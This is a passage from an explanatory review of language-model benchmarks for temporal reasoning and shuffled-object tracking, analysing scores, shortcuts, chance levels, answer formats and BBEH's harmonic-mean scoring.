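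The order of the facts should not matter, since each fact stands on its own. With the facts in random order, the models averaged 59%. Sorting them first by start time raised the average only to 60% or 61%, depending on how ties were broken. Sorting them first by the entity at the end of each sentence raised it to 72%, and Claude 3 Sonnet's score rose from 46% to 74%. Grouping related facts helped much more than putting events in chronological order, which suggests that many of the errors came from failing to find the right facts. Each printed temporal-sequence item lists sightings of one person in chronological order, so the right facts are easy to find.

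The other part of Test of Time has 1,850 arithmetic questions. Fifteen people helped expand an initial set of questions, and the researchers then wrote programs that fill in new dates and calculate the answers. The average scores were 86% for time zones, 69% for adding to or subtracting from a date, 42% for scheduling and 15% for durations.

The scheduling questions are the closest to temporal-sequence puzzles. In the example with Lucas and Asher, the shared free times are 11 to 12 and 4 to 5, each with room for two half-hour starts. To reach the answer, 4, the model has to compare the intervals and then count the starts rather than copy a listed time. GPT-4o got 53% of these questions right, but a wrong answer could come from an error in either step.

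On duration questions, about 21% of GPT-4's errors and 25% of Gemini 1.5 Pro's were within one day of the right answer. In the example with Stella and William, a model that leaves out 29 February 2000 would answer 691 instead of 692. A test that accepts only the exact number scores this model the same as one that cannot do the calculation at all.

### Testing the split between arithmetic and meaning

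Fatemi and colleagues' results give reason to doubt their treatment of temporal arithmetic and temporal semantics as separate skills that researchers can measure and improve independently. Averaged over the models, accuracy was about 63% on the semantic part and 51% on the arithmetic part. Within each part, accuracy on the easiest and hardest types of question differed by 60 points or more, so the part a question belongs to is a poor guide to its difficulty.

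In *Keeping Time vs. Understanding Time*, Abbood, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) tested the split by training models. If arithmetic questions all depend on one skill, a model that improves on them in one benchmark should also improve on them in another. They used the two parts of Test of Time and two similar groups of tasks from TRAM, a multiple-choice benchmark whose ten tasks range from durations and typical times to natural language inference. They trained six models with 3 to 12 billion parameters on one group at a time. During training, each model wrote several answers to each question and was rewarded for the correct ones.

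After training on one group of questions, the models improved by an average of 6.8 to 23.1 percentage points on new questions from that group. On questions of the same type from the other benchmark, their scores changed by −3.2 to +1.1 points. For example, training on arithmetic in Test of Time made models slightly worse at arithmetic in TRAM.

In the one apparent success, training on TRAM's arithmetic tasks raised scores on its semantic tasks by 11.1 points. But both groups of tasks use the same prompt and ask for a letter as the answer. When Abbood and colleagues read the responses, they found that the models had mostly learned to give their answers in a form the scoring program could read, so a gain on a test of temporal reasoning can involve hardly any learning about time.

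The main result is also harder to interpret because the answer formats differ. Test of Time requires structured answers rather than letters, so a model might learn something general about dates in one format and fail to show it in the other. The researchers reply that the same training method transfers between mathematics benchmarks. This makes the format less likely to explain the whole result but doesn't rule that out, because small models may need more varied examples before they learn anything general. In one trial with a larger model, Qwen3-32B, training on TRAM's arithmetic raised arithmetic scores on Test of Time by 3.7 points, though results for other transfers were mixed.

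They also checked whether the two types of question make different demands. GPT-4o rated questions from nine datasets on 18 scales, including quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and several kinds of knowledge. In the semantic part of Test of Time, 679 questions scored at least 3 out of 5 for quantitative reasoning, compared with 41 in the arithmetic part. Some "semantic" questions require counting events or calculating durations. Across the datasets, quantitative reasoning was the single highest-rated demand in only 15 of 8,530 training questions, and logical reasoning in one.

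The researchers also trained the models on 428 difficult questions in logic, mathematics and other subjects unrelated to time. The models got better at quantitative and logical reasoning, but their average accuracy on questions about time fell by only 0.06 points. Weak general reasoning was probably not the main thing limiting their accuracy on those questions.

Abbood and colleagues argue that the main obstacle is knowledge. After training on questions about time, the models improved most on questions that GPT-4o had rated as demanding everyday knowledge, social science or reading comprehension. The researchers conclude that the benchmarks largely test whether models remember how time usually works.

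This conclusion goes further than the evidence. A few hundred training steps on date puzzles are unlikely to teach a model much social science, so the improvement on those questions may come from better reading or better-formatted answers. The ratings are also uncertain. Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite's scores for everyday knowledge averaged 1.59 points lower than GPT-4o's. GPT-4o seems to have rated questions on specialized topics highly even when the prompt contained all the necessary facts. With Gemini's ratings, knowledge still improved more than reasoning, but the gain was mostly in knowledge of social science. Neither version explains the semantic questions in Test of Time well, where a model cannot remember facts about E11 and R21.

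### The same puzzle with and without facts to remember

Wang and Dong (2026), in *Measuring Iterative Temporal Reasoning with Time Puzzles*, provide clearer evidence about knowledge because they changed only whether a model needed it. Each of their 600 puzzles lists several conditions, and the model has to find every date that meets all of them. If C(t) is the set of dates that satisfy condition t, the answer is

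A = C(t₁) ∩ C(t₂) ∩ … ∩ C(tₙ).

A simple puzzle of this kind might ask which Mondays in February fell after the 15th in the year the Berlin Wall fell. The year is 1989, when the Mondays in February were the 6th, 13th, 20th and 27th, so the answer is the 20th and 27th. The temporal-sequence puzzle has the same structure, because each sighting rules out some of the possible times.

Wang and Dong also wrote a second version of every puzzle that states the relevant dates directly, such as "1989" instead of the fall of the Berlin Wall. An answer counted as correct only if it contained all the right dates and no others. None of the models in this comparison could use web search or other tools:

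| Model | Model has to know the facts | Dates stated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 84.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.2% | 63.0% |
| GPT-5 nano | 15.8% | 60.2% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 9.3% | 41.8% |

GPT-5 was the best of 13 models released in 2025, and stating the dates removed about two thirds of its errors. GPT-4.1 scored more than twice as high as the much smaller GPT-5 nano on the original puzzles, but they were less than three points apart when the dates were stated. Most of GPT-4.1's advantage came from knowing more facts, so the original scores alone overstate how much better it reasons about dates.

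Web search helped, but the models that used it still nearly always did better when the puzzle stated the dates. The errors they still made with the dates stated must have other causes, such as getting weekdays wrong or losing track of a condition. People find the puzzles difficult too. One of the two researchers got about 80% of 30 original puzzles right using a web browser, though one person's score is only a rough guide.

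### How a date looks to the model

A model can also have trouble with a date before any reasoning starts, because it reads text as tokens and may split the date in unhelpful places. For example, Gemma 3 splits the numbers in the Hausa date "Oktoba 10, 2034" into single digits and the name of the month into three pieces.

Bhatia, Isa and colleagues (2026), in *What Really Controls Temporal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, studied whether such splits cause errors. They translated 750 English questions into German, Chinese, Arabic and Hausa and wrote each in four date formats, for a total of 15,000. Some formats use the Islamic or Chinese lunar calendar. The questions involve date arithmetic, time zones and the order of events. To measure how badly a model breaks up a date, the researchers used a score from 0 to 1:

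F = 0.2 × split + 0.2 × delimiter + 0.1 × ΔN + 0.5 × θ.

Here "split" is 1 if the model breaks up a unit such as the year, and "delimiter" is 1 if it loses a separator. ΔN is the number of extra tokens, and θ measures how far the pieces differ from a sensible division into day, month and year. The weights come from people's ratings of how serious different splits are.

The researchers also looked for an internal timeline. They took the numbers that represent each year from 1990 to 2024 inside a model and checked how well a linear formula could recover the year from them. If the formula works well, the model arranges the years roughly along a line.

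Models with a clearer timeline tended to answer more questions correctly in English and Chinese, with correlations of 0.77 and 0.75, but the correlation in Hausa was only 0.10. Splitting dates into pieces correlated strongly with lower accuracy on date arithmetic in Hausa (−0.97) and Arabic (−0.89), but only weakly in English (−0.17). The researchers suggest that models see so many split-up English dates in training that they learn to put them back together. Hausa has about a thousandth as much text as English in the web collection they consulted.

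The near-perfect correlation in Hausa is hard to reconcile with the results for individual models. Gemma 3's tokenizer breaks up ordinary Hausa dates more than almost any other in the study (0.33), yet the 4B version of the model scored 46.3% in Hausa, second only to GPT-4o. The gpt-oss tokenizer breaks them up much less (0.13), but gpt-oss-20B scored 2.0%. These scores cover all three tasks, not only date arithmetic, but such large exceptions suggest that splitting is at most one of several causes. The researchers note that their evidence is correlational and that two languages are too few to represent all languages with little training text.

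Some scores probably reflect the test conditions too. GPT-4o scored 71.3% in Arabic but 54.3% in English on translations of the same questions, and the 14B version of Qwen3 scored less than half as high as the 4B version. The models were given no worked examples of reasoning, and another language model judged their responses. Some of the lower scores may come from answers that the judge could not interpret.

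Even so, the design exposes a weakness in the usual split between arithmetic and understanding temporal relations. Translating a question or changing its date format does not alter the events or the amount of time between them, so neither ability can fully explain a change in accuracy. Some conversions to other calendars add a calculation, so comparisons within one calendar are more informative.

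The temporal-sequence puzzle is hard to classify. It resembles the scheduling questions that Fatemi and colleagues count as arithmetic, but solving it requires no addition or subtraction. Checking whether a possible visit conflicts with a sighting takes the same comparison as checking whether 1932 falls between two other years, which they count as semantic. To test this comparison more directly, researchers could present the same schedule as clock times, as dates and as page ranges in a book, with overlapping entries and no wrong options that repeat the text. A model that compares intervals should do about equally well on each version. A model that failed only on the dates would probably have trouble reading or remembering dates rather than comparing intervals.

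## Tracking shuffled objects: the task and its shortcuts

The swaps in an object-tracking puzzle have to be followed in order because each one acts on the result of those before it, whereas the sightings in a temporal-sequence puzzle could come in any order without changing the answer. The BIG-bench task called tracking shuffled objects has versions with three, five and seven people. Most items involve balls, books or dance partners. *GRACE* (2023) reprints an item about presents, and *Agent Instructs Large Language Models to be General Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2023) has one about a football team whose positions include benchwarmer and cheerleader.

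*The Wisdom of Hindsight Makes Language Models Better Instruction Followers* (2023) reprints a five-person item in full. Alice has a pink ball, Bob a white one, Claire a red one, Dave a purple one and Eve a yellow one. Alice and Dave swap balls, then Claire and Eve, Alice and Bob, Dave and Claire, and finally Alice and Claire. The model must complete the sentence "At the end of the game, Alice has the" with one of the five colours. The answer is pink, the colour she started with.

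Each puzzle has as many swaps as people, and the answer options are the objects they start with. Chance accuracy is therefore 1/3, 1/5 or 1/7 for groups of three, five or seven people. BBH has 250 items for each group size.

### Swaps as permutations

At every point in the story, each person has exactly one object and no two people have the same one. Such an arrangement is a permutation of the objects. A swap is a transposition, a permutation that exchanges two things and leaves the rest alone. If s(p) is the object that person p holds, a swap between p and q produces a new state s′ with

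s′(p) = s(q), s′(q) = s(p), and s′(r) = s(r) for everyone else.

*Tree of Problems* (2024) works through a three-person item about books. Here (B C) stands for a swap between Bob and Claire, and (A B) for one between Alice and Bob.

| Swap | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Ulysses | Frankenstein | Lolita |
| (B C) | Ulysses | Lolita | Frankenstein |
| (A B) | Lolita | Ulysses | Frankenstein |
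| (B C) | Lolita | Frankenstein | Ulysses |

Each row has to contain all three titles once, so some errors are easy to spot. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought* includes a faulty solution that swaps the wrong pair and ends up with a white ball and two pink ones, though the game started with a white, a purple and a pink. A reader can tell this is wrong without knowing the answer. But this check doesn't catch a solution that leaves out a swap, because the remaining swaps still produce a valid permutation.

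The order of the swaps matters. Suppose Alice, Bob and Claire start with a, b and c. If Alice and Bob swap first and then Bob and Claire, the state goes from (a, b, c) to (b, a, c) and then to (b, c, a). If Bob and Claire swap first and then Alice and Bob, it goes to (a, c, b) and then to (c, a, b), so each person ends up with a different item than in the first case.

Writing τ₁ to τₙ for the swaps in the order of the story, the final state is

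sₙ = s₀ ∘ τ₁ ∘ τ₂ ∘ … ∘ τₙ,

where s₀ is the starting state and the rightmost function applies first. To find out what Claire has after (A B) and (B C), start with Claire and read the swaps from last to first. She got her object from Bob, who got it from Alice, so she has a.

### What two shortcuts would score

The simplest shortcut is to ignore the swaps and answer with the person's starting object. A more tempting one is to apply only the swaps that name the person in the question. Only those swaps change what that person is holding, but earlier swaps between other people can change what the person receives. In the example with (A B) and (B C), only the last swap names Claire, so this own-swaps shortcut gives her Bob's starting object, b. She actually receives a, because Bob had already traded b for it. BIG-Bench Extra Hard reports models making this mistake.

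How often would the own-swaps shortcut be right by luck? Suppose there are three people and three swaps, and each swap is equally likely to involve any of the three pairs. This gives 3³ = 27 equally likely sequences. If the question is about Alice, only swaps between Bob and Claire can mislead the shortcut:

| Swaps between Bob and Claire | Sequences | Shortcut is right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 8 |
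| One, in last place | 4 | 4 |
| One, in first place | 4 | 2 |
| One, in the middle | 4 | 0 |
| Two | 6 | 4 |
| Three | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 27 | 19 |

A final swap between Bob and Claire cannot affect Alice. If they swap first, the shortcut fails when Alice then swaps with both of them. If they swap between two of Alice's swaps, it always fails. Two consecutive swaps between them cancel out. The shortcut is right in 19 of 27 cases, or 70%, more than twice the chance level. If BIG-bench drew its swaps this way, a model could score 70% on the three-person items without tracking anyone else.

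### How the real items choose their swaps

The actual items seem to be more carefully constructed. *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026) reports that everyone takes part in at least one swap and no pair swaps twice in a row.

Seven items printed in papers support this description. *A Theoretical Understanding of Chain-of-Thought*, *GRACE* and *Tree of Problems* together contain four different three-person items with complete lists of swaps. *The Wisdom of Hindsight* has one with five people and one with seven, and *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) has another with five. All seven follow both rules, which would happen only about once in 300 times if the pairs were drawn freely.

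The rules change the scores of the shortcuts considerably. These figures assume that every allowed sequence is equally likely:

| Strategy | Three people | Five people | Seven people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| Starting object, free draws | 33% | 23% | 19% |
| Starting object, with both rules | 33% | 12% | 8% |
| Own swaps only, free draws | 70% | 54% | 49% |
| Own swaps only, with both rules | 33% | 43% | 43% |

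With three people, the rules exclude 15 of the 27 sequences. The own-swaps shortcut gets all 15 right, because two identical swaps in a row cancel out and leave only one swap. It gets four of the remaining 12 right, which is exactly chance.

The own-swaps shortcut still scores 43% with five or seven people, two or three times the chance level, so Zollicoffer and colleagues' claim that the rules exclude trivial surface shortcuts is too strong for these larger groups. On a set of 250 five-person items, a guesser would rarely score more than five points above or below 20%. A model that scores 43% is clearly not guessing, but it may still be ignoring the other people's swaps.

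Wrong answers can help to distinguish these possibilities. In the five-person item from *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Claire swaps her black ball for Alice's brown one. She later swaps with Dave, who by then has traded his green ball for Eve's yellow one, so the correct answer is "yellow". A model that ignores all the swaps would answer "black", while one that applies only Claire's swaps would answer "green". Researchers could count how many of a model's errors match each shortcut. If the model were guessing at random, each of the four wrong options would account for about a quarter of its errors.

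### A complete solution for three people

After three swaps among three people, one person always has their own starting object back and the other two hold each other's. A permutation is odd if it takes an odd number of transpositions, or swaps of two objects, to produce it, and no permutation is both odd and even. Three swaps therefore produce an odd permutation, and the only odd permutations of three objects are the three single transpositions. So answering with the starting object scores exactly one third, with or without the extra rules.

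Because no pair swaps twice in a row, the three-person items come in only two patterns:

| Pattern | Who ends up with each other's objects |
|---|---|
| Three different pairs swap | The pair in the middle swap |
| The same pair swaps first and last | The pair that never swaps directly |

The item about books has the second pattern. Bob and Claire make the first and last swaps, and Alice and Claire, who never swap with each other, end up with each other's books. The item with the yellow, blue and pink balls has the first pattern, so the reader who noticed only its middle swap didn't get the right answer just by luck. Applying only the middle swap gives the right answer for everyone in half of the 12 allowed sequences and for no one in the other half, so it scores 50%.

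Using both patterns gives the right answer every time. A model trained on many three-person items could learn this rule, just as it could learn to count coin flips, and score 100% without tracking any objects. Whether any model does this is unknown, and the three-person score alone could not show it.

The same property means that some reading errors don't change the answer. Carrying out the swaps in reverse order produces the inverse permutation, and a single exchange is its own inverse, so a model that processed all three swaps backwards would still get every three-person item right. Switching the order of only the first two swaps in the item with the balls, however, would change what all three people have. A model could also confuse "What does Alice have?" with "Who has Alice's object?" and still identify the right object, because if Alice has Bob's object, Bob has hers. With five or seven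 people, either error can lead to a wrong answer.

Models can fail at a tracking task even when it has a simple shortcut. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* (2026) tests models that process both images and text on videos of objects being moved around. With two objects, the final position depends only on whether the number of swaps is odd or even, yet the models did not do significantly better than guessing. The videos test vision as well as reasoning, so the models may have failed to see the swaps. A written story avoids this problem because it names every pair of objects that is swapped.

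### What the number of swaps hides

Rezaee, Camacho-Collados and Pilehvar (2025), in *Exploring State Tracking Capabilities of Large Language Models*, object that the number of swaps in the BIG-bench task varies too little for a thorough analysis. The number of swaps also rises with the number of people. If a model does worse with seven people than with three, the cause could be the four extra swaps, the four extra names or the lower chance of a lucky guess. *Can Vision-Language Models Solve the Shell Game?* criticizes a set of video clips for a similar reason. The clips have two to four cups and up to 16 swaps, so one average score mixes different chance levels and numbers of swaps.

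Adding people to an item makes the story longer but does not lengthen the typical chain of handovers behind the answer. Every swap moves two objects, so n swaps among n people involve 2n handovers. That is an average of two per object, whether there are three, five or seven people.

In the seven-person item in *The Wisdom of Hindsight*, Alice ends up with a black ball that started with Fred. Fred gives it to Claire in the second swap, and Claire gives it to Alice in the fifth. The other five swaps have no effect on the answer. The difficulty is in finding the two relevant swaps, one of which does not mention Alice.

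Working backwards makes this much easier. The solver starts with Alice, goes through the list of swaps from the end, and switches to the other person's name whenever the current name appears. Alice becomes Claire, Claire becomes Fred, and Fred's starting ball is black. Zollicoffer and colleagues write that correct solutions require an explicit state that the model updates step by step, but the backward method updates only one name and never represents what the other six people have. Unlike shortcuts that sometimes fail, it is correct for every possible list of swaps. A right answer is therefore weak evidence that a model has kept track of the whole state.

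*Tree of Problems* changes the three-person question to ask for everyone's object. Answering it requires the complete final state, although a model could still find that by tracing each person separately. The change also makes guessing harder, since there are six ways to give three books to three people and a random guess is right one time in six. A guesser who knew that three swaps among three people always have the same result as one swap could rule out half of the arrangements and be right one time in three.

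With a fixed number of swaps, a low score also cannot show where a model starts to fail. Rezaee and colleagues extended the task to up to ten swaps. Without written steps, GPT-3.5 scored 100% before any swap, 62% after one and 25% after three. Three-swap items alone would have given only the 25% score, which could not distinguish a model that loses track after the first swap from one that never understood the story.

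### Letting a program keep track

A model can also write a program that solves the item. For the five-person item about Alice's pink ball, a Python program could look like this:

```python
ball = {"Alice": "pink", "Bob": "white", "Claire": "red",
        "Dave": "purple", "Eve": "yellow"}

def swap(p, q):
    ball[p], ball[q] = ball[q], ball[p]

swap("Alice", "Dave")
swap("Claire", "Eve")
swap("Alice", "Bob")
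swap("Dave", "Claire")
swap("Alice", "Claire")
print(ball["Alice"])
```

To write this program, the model has to represent each swap as an exchange of two balls, copy the names correctly and keep the sentences in order. It doesn't need to track who has which ball, because the computer does that when it runs the program. The model is only translating the story into code, and each line depends on only one sentence. A longer story would need more lines, but none of them would be harder to write.

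Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Excel in Complex Logical Reasoning with Formal Language?*, compared ordinary text answers with three kinds of program. Besides Python, they used Z3, which searches for values that satisfy a set of logical conditions, and a constraint solver, which does something similar for variables with a limited list of possible values. The models saw no solved examples but could revise their programs in three rounds. QwQ-32B, a model that writes a long chain of thought before it answers, did almost perfectly:

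| Items | Text | Python | Z3 | Constraint solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three people | 100% | 100% | 100% | 99.2% |
| Five people | 100% | 100% | 98.8% | 98.0% |
| Seven people | 100% | 100% | 96.8% | 99.2% |

Python suits the task because assigning a new value replaces the old one. Conditions in Z3 do not overwrite earlier ones, so a natural translation needs a new variable for each person after each swap, and conditions stating that everyone who did not take part still has the same ball. Leaving out one of these conditions could allow several answers. This may explain some of the small losses with Z3, but two to eight errors in 250 items are too few to support a firm conclusion.

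Perfect scores in both text and Python make it impossible to compare the two skills. The scores differ on the harder version of the task in BIG-Bench Extra Hard, where QwQ-32B scored 41.5% in text but only 0.5% with Python. Only 2% of its programs ran at all, so the low score mostly reflects a failure to produce working code and is almost no evidence of how well the model tracks objects. Jiang and colleagues found that GPT-4o did better on the harder task with Python than with any of the other formats, so QwQ-32B's low score doesn't show that Python is a bad choice for that task.

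A program can print the right answer without carrying out the swaps. QwQ-32B could work out the answer in its chain of thought and then write a program that just prints "pink". Researchers can check for this by changing the colours at the top of the program and running it again. If Alice starts with a green ball instead of a pink one, a program that carries out the swaps will print "green", while one with a fixed answer will still print "pink".

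## The harder calendar and swap tasks of BIG-Bench Extra Hard

QwQ-32B's near-perfect scores on the old swap items were not unusual by 2025. Gemini 2.0 Flash, a general-purpose Google model, got every swap item right and solved 247 of the 250 temporal-sequence puzzles (98.8%). A better model could have solved only three more, so the puzzles could no longer measure how much better it was.

Kazemi and colleagues built BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH) to replace each of the 23 BBH tasks with a harder one that tests a similar ability. They attribute the problem with BBH to high accuracy from random guessing, short inputs, questions that take only a few steps to solve, and shortcuts.

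Chance levels matter because guessing hides ignorance. If a model can solve a share k of the items and guesses among m options on the rest, its expected score is

k + (1 − k)/m.

A model that can solve half of the temporal-sequence puzzles, which have four options, and guesses randomly on the rest would score 62.5% on average. If it could solve half of the three-person swap items and guessed on the rest, it would score about 67%.

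Short inputs and few steps make a test easy, but a right answer can still be good evidence of the intended ability. Shortcuts weaken that evidence however hard the test is. Making a task longer makes it harder, but doesn't strengthen the evidence unless the new version also blocks the shortcuts.

Gemini 2.0 Flash did far worse on the replacements:

| Task | BBH | BBEH |
|---|---|---|
| Temporal sequences | 98.8% | 0.5% |
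| Shuffled objects | 100% | 9% |

Each new task has 200 problems, so 0.5% is one right answer. The new calendar task changes the number of people, the number of days, the constraints and the form of the answer, so the comparison cannot show which of these changes caused the difference.

### The longest meeting and the number of options

The new calendar task gives the model several people's weekly schedules and constraints on when they can meet. The model has to find the length of the longest meeting everyone can attend and how many different times would allow a meeting of that length. It has to get both numbers right.

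In a much smaller case, Ana, Ben and Chloe want to meet on Monday or Tuesday between 9am and 1pm, starting on the hour or half hour. Chloe also needs a half-hour break on Tuesday, at any time between 10:30am and 11:30am.

| Busy times | Monday | Tuesday |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | 9am to 10am | 9am to 9:30am |
| Ben | 11:30am to 12pm | 11:30am to 1pm |
| Chloe | 12:30pm to 1pm | Only her break |

On Monday, all three are free from 10am to 11:30am and from 12pm to 12:30pm. On Tuesday, they are free from 9:30am to 11:30am except for Chloe's break, which she can take at 11am. That leaves 9:30am to 11am for the meeting. The longest possible meeting is therefore 90 minutes, with one option on each day, so the answer is "90, 2".

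Without the break, the solver could subtract each person's busy times from the day, as in the old puzzle, keep the times when everyone is free, then measure the longest stretch and count the starting times that fit. This method fails with a flexible break because Chloe's free time depends on when the meeting is held. The solver has to try a meeting time and check whether she still has half an hour left for the break.

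Several mistakes lead to plausible answers:

| Mistake | Answer |
|---|---|
| Forgetting the break | 120, 1 |
| Assuming that the break must start at 10:30am | 90, 1 |
| Checking only Monday | 90, 1 |
| Putting the break at 9:30am | 90, 2 |

Three of these four solutions would pass a test that required only the length. Requiring the number of options as well would catch two of the three. The remaining mistake moves Tuesday's meeting to 10am, which changes neither its length nor the number of options. Requiring the actual times would catch it.

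The old shortcuts don't work here because there are no answer choices to eliminate, and the answer is a pair of numbers that need not appear in the schedules. Looking for times that occur only once doesn't help either, because every time in Monday's table occurs only once. A model could still guess a common pair, such as 30 minutes and one option, but that should rarely succeed unless the answers are very unevenly distributed.

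### Swaps that cancel and actions with names

Kazemi and colleagues made the swap task harder in two ways. Some problems contain many swaps that cancel each other out. Others give names to actions and later repeat an action by name, without restating who takes part.

The old BBH items seem to have avoided identical swaps in a row, which cancel out. Suppose Alice and Bob swap, Claire and Dave swap twice, Alice and Bob swap again, and finally Bob and Claire swap. Using initials for the pairs, a solver can shorten the story like this:

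(A B)(C D)(C D)(A B)(B C) → (A B)(A B)(B C) → (B C).

Removing the two swaps between Claire and Dave leaves the two swaps between Alice and Bob next to each other, so they cancel as well. Only one of the five swaps affects the final state.

Cancelling swaps can greatly shorten the task. If a story has 101 swaps and 94 of them cancel in pairs, seven remain, as many as in an old seven-person item. Suppose a model carries out each swap correctly 99% of the time and any error spoils the answer. It would complete all 101 swaps without an error 36% of the time (0.99¹⁰¹), but the remaining seven 93% of the time. A high score could therefore come from tracking a long series of swaps accurately or from recognising that most of them cancel. Cancelling always preserves the right answer, unlike the shortcuts that HANS tests for.

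Adding these cancelling pairs doesn't defeat the own-swaps shortcut, which applies only the swaps that name the person in the question. If a pair involves that person, the shortcut applies both swaps and they cancel out. If it involves only other people, the shortcut ignores both. Neither case changes the shortcut's answer, so it is right on the long story whenever it is right on the shortened one. The padding therefore tests whether a model stays accurate over a long story more than whether it tracks the other people.

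Named actions make a search for the person's name less useful. Suppose Alice, Bob and Claire start with a, b and c:

| Step | Alice | Bob | Claire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | a | b | c |
| Action 1: Alice and Bob swap | b | a | c |
| Action 2: Bob and Claire swap | b | c | a |
| Repeat Action 1 | c | b | a |

The last instruction changes what Alice has without mentioning her. A model that looks only for sentences containing "Alice" would miss it and answer "b". To answer correctly, the model has to find the definition of Action 1, which may be far back in a long problem, and apply it to the current state.

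The model also has to remember that the action is a swap between two people, not two particular objects. Action 1 first exchanged a and b. A model that exchanged them again would give Alice a, Bob c and Claire b, which is wrong for all three. Old BBH items could not reveal this confusion because every swap named the people involved.

A model can still solve both variants by working backwards from the question and following only one name at a time. The new task adds steps and some lookups to this method, but it doesn't require the model to represent what everyone has.

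### The scores of early 2025

Kazemi and colleagues also tested models that write a long chain of thought, including DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o3-mini at its "high" setting, which allows the longest reasoning.

| Model | Calendar task | Swap task |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.5% | 9% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0% | 6% |
| o3-mini (high) | 68.5% | 49.5% |

These scores are now mainly of historical interest, but the difference between the two reasoning models is still informative. Both wrote long solutions, yet one solved more than two thirds of the calendar problems and the other solved none. On the swap task, Jiang and colleagues tested QwQ-32B, a far smaller model than DeepSeek R1, with text answers, and it scored 41.5%. Their setup was different, but the gap is large enough to doubt that R1's 6% reflects only its ability to follow swaps.

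A model can also fail by reaching the limit that developers and testers set on its output before it gives an answer. This happened to Gemini 2.0 Flash on about 25% of the swap problems. It answered 9% correctly and about 66% incorrectly, so most of its failures had another cause.

Gemini 2.0 Flash was right on about 12% (9/75) of the problems it finished. Random guessing among seven objects, as in the largest version of the old task, would score 14%. If the new problems have that many options, the model's 9% score is no evidence that it could follow the swaps at all.

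Two models could understand the story equally well and still differ in how often they finish, because how soon a model runs out of room depends partly on how it writes its solution. With seven people and 100 swaps, a model that lists what everyone has after every swap writes down 700 pairs of a person and an object. One that works backwards writes at most 100 names, and one that first removes the cancelling swaps may need only a few lines.

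### Wrong answers and missing answers

*What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?* (2026) shows how much missing answers can affect scores across all 23 tasks. It reports how often five open models were right on a single try and how often the scoring program could not find an answer in their output. The last column gives the accuracy divided by the share of outputs that had an answer.

| Model | Right | No answer found | Right when an answer was found |
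|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.9% | 42.9% | 14% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 20.3% | 4.3% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 17.2% | 34.9% | 26% |
| Skywork-OR1 32B | 20.2% | 49.6% | 40% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 19.1% | 58.3% | 46% |

The last four models are about three points apart in ordinary accuracy, but GPT-OSS 20B scores more than twice as high as Llama 3.3 70B when only outputs with an answer are counted. That higher figure probably overstates its ability, because a model is more likely to finish easy problems than hard ones. If GPT-OSS 20B had always given a readable answer, its score could have been anywhere from 19% to 77%.

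Output limits are a likely explanation for the unreadable answers from GPT-OSS 20B and Skywork-OR1, whose median outputs were 17,000 to 19,000 characters long. They are a less obvious explanation for Llama 3.1 8B, whose median output was only about 2,100 characters. That is nearly the same as Llama 3.3 70B's, yet Llama 3.1 8B failed to give a readable answer ten times as often. It may have not followed the required format or repeated itself on some problems, but researchers would have to read the outputs to tell.

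Some BBEH problems are too long for a model's context window (the amount of text it can process at once). *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 language model, counts these problems as wrong. This is a reasonable way to measure what a model can do in practice, but these errors don't show whether it can follow swaps or compare calendars.

Giving models several tries does not solve the problem. Llama 3.1 8B was right at least once in eight tries on 21.0% of the problems and GPT-OSS 20B on 20.8%, although GPT-OSS 20B was right more than twice as often on a single try. Repeated tries reward guessing, since someone who guesses at random among seven objects eight times will be right at least once with probability 1 − (6/7)⁸, or 71%.

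### Hard for whom

Kazemi and colleagues set the difficulty of each task using two reference models from Google's Gemini family, one general-purpose and one specialized in reasoning. They made each task harder until both models scored below 70%. This ensures that the benchmark has room for improvement when it is released, but it also means that its difficulty depends partly on those two models.

A model trained similarly to those used to select the tasks probably shares their weaknesses, while a model from another company may have different ones that the selection didn't target. This could explain some of o3-mini's lead over the Gemini models. It probably doesn't explain much of the gap on the calendar task, because DeepSeek R1 also came from another company and scored zero.

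Selecting tasks because models fail them also doesn't show why the tasks are difficult. A designer can lower a model's score by adding a constraint that requires more reasoning or by adding text that fills up the model's output, and either change brings the task closer to the threshold.

The way Kazemi and colleagues combine the 23 tasks gives a lot of weight to the worst ones. They use the harmonic mean and add one percentage point to each accuracy aᵢ first, because otherwise a single zero would make the whole mean zero:

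H = 23 / Σᵢ 1/(aᵢ + 1).

Suppose a model scores 60% on 22 tasks and 0% on the calendar task. Its ordinary average is 57%, but its harmonic mean is about 17%. If it then solves 20 of the 200 calendar problems, the ordinary average hardly changes, while the harmonic mean rises to about 51%. A low harmonic mean can therefore come from very low scores on one or two tasks, and it doesn't show whether poor reasoning or the output limit caused them.

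The choice of average changes the main results considerably. In the original experiments, the best general-purpose model had a harmonic mean of 9.8% and answered 23.9% of all problems correctly. For the best reasoning model, the figures were 44.8% and 54.2%. Missing answers may widen such differences. In *What Makes a Latent Thought Valid?*, GPT-OSS 20B and Llama 3.3 70B had almost the same ordinary accuracy, but their harmonic means were 4.0% and 8.7%.

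BBEH also has a mini version with 20 problems from each task, 460 in total. That may be enough for a rough overall score, but not for judging one task. A model that can solve half of all calendar problems could easily get from 6 to 14 of the 20 right.

### Scores from 2026

The highest published BBEH score appears to be 74.4%, reported in *Gemma 4 31B*, Google DeepMind's model card for a family of models with publicly available weights. The card has no date, but Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, had tested Gemma 4 by 6 April 2026.

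| Model | BBEH |
|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 74.4% |
| Gemma 4 26B A4B | 64.8% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 53.0% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 33.1% |
| Gemma 4 E2B | 21.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B, without thinking | 19.3% |

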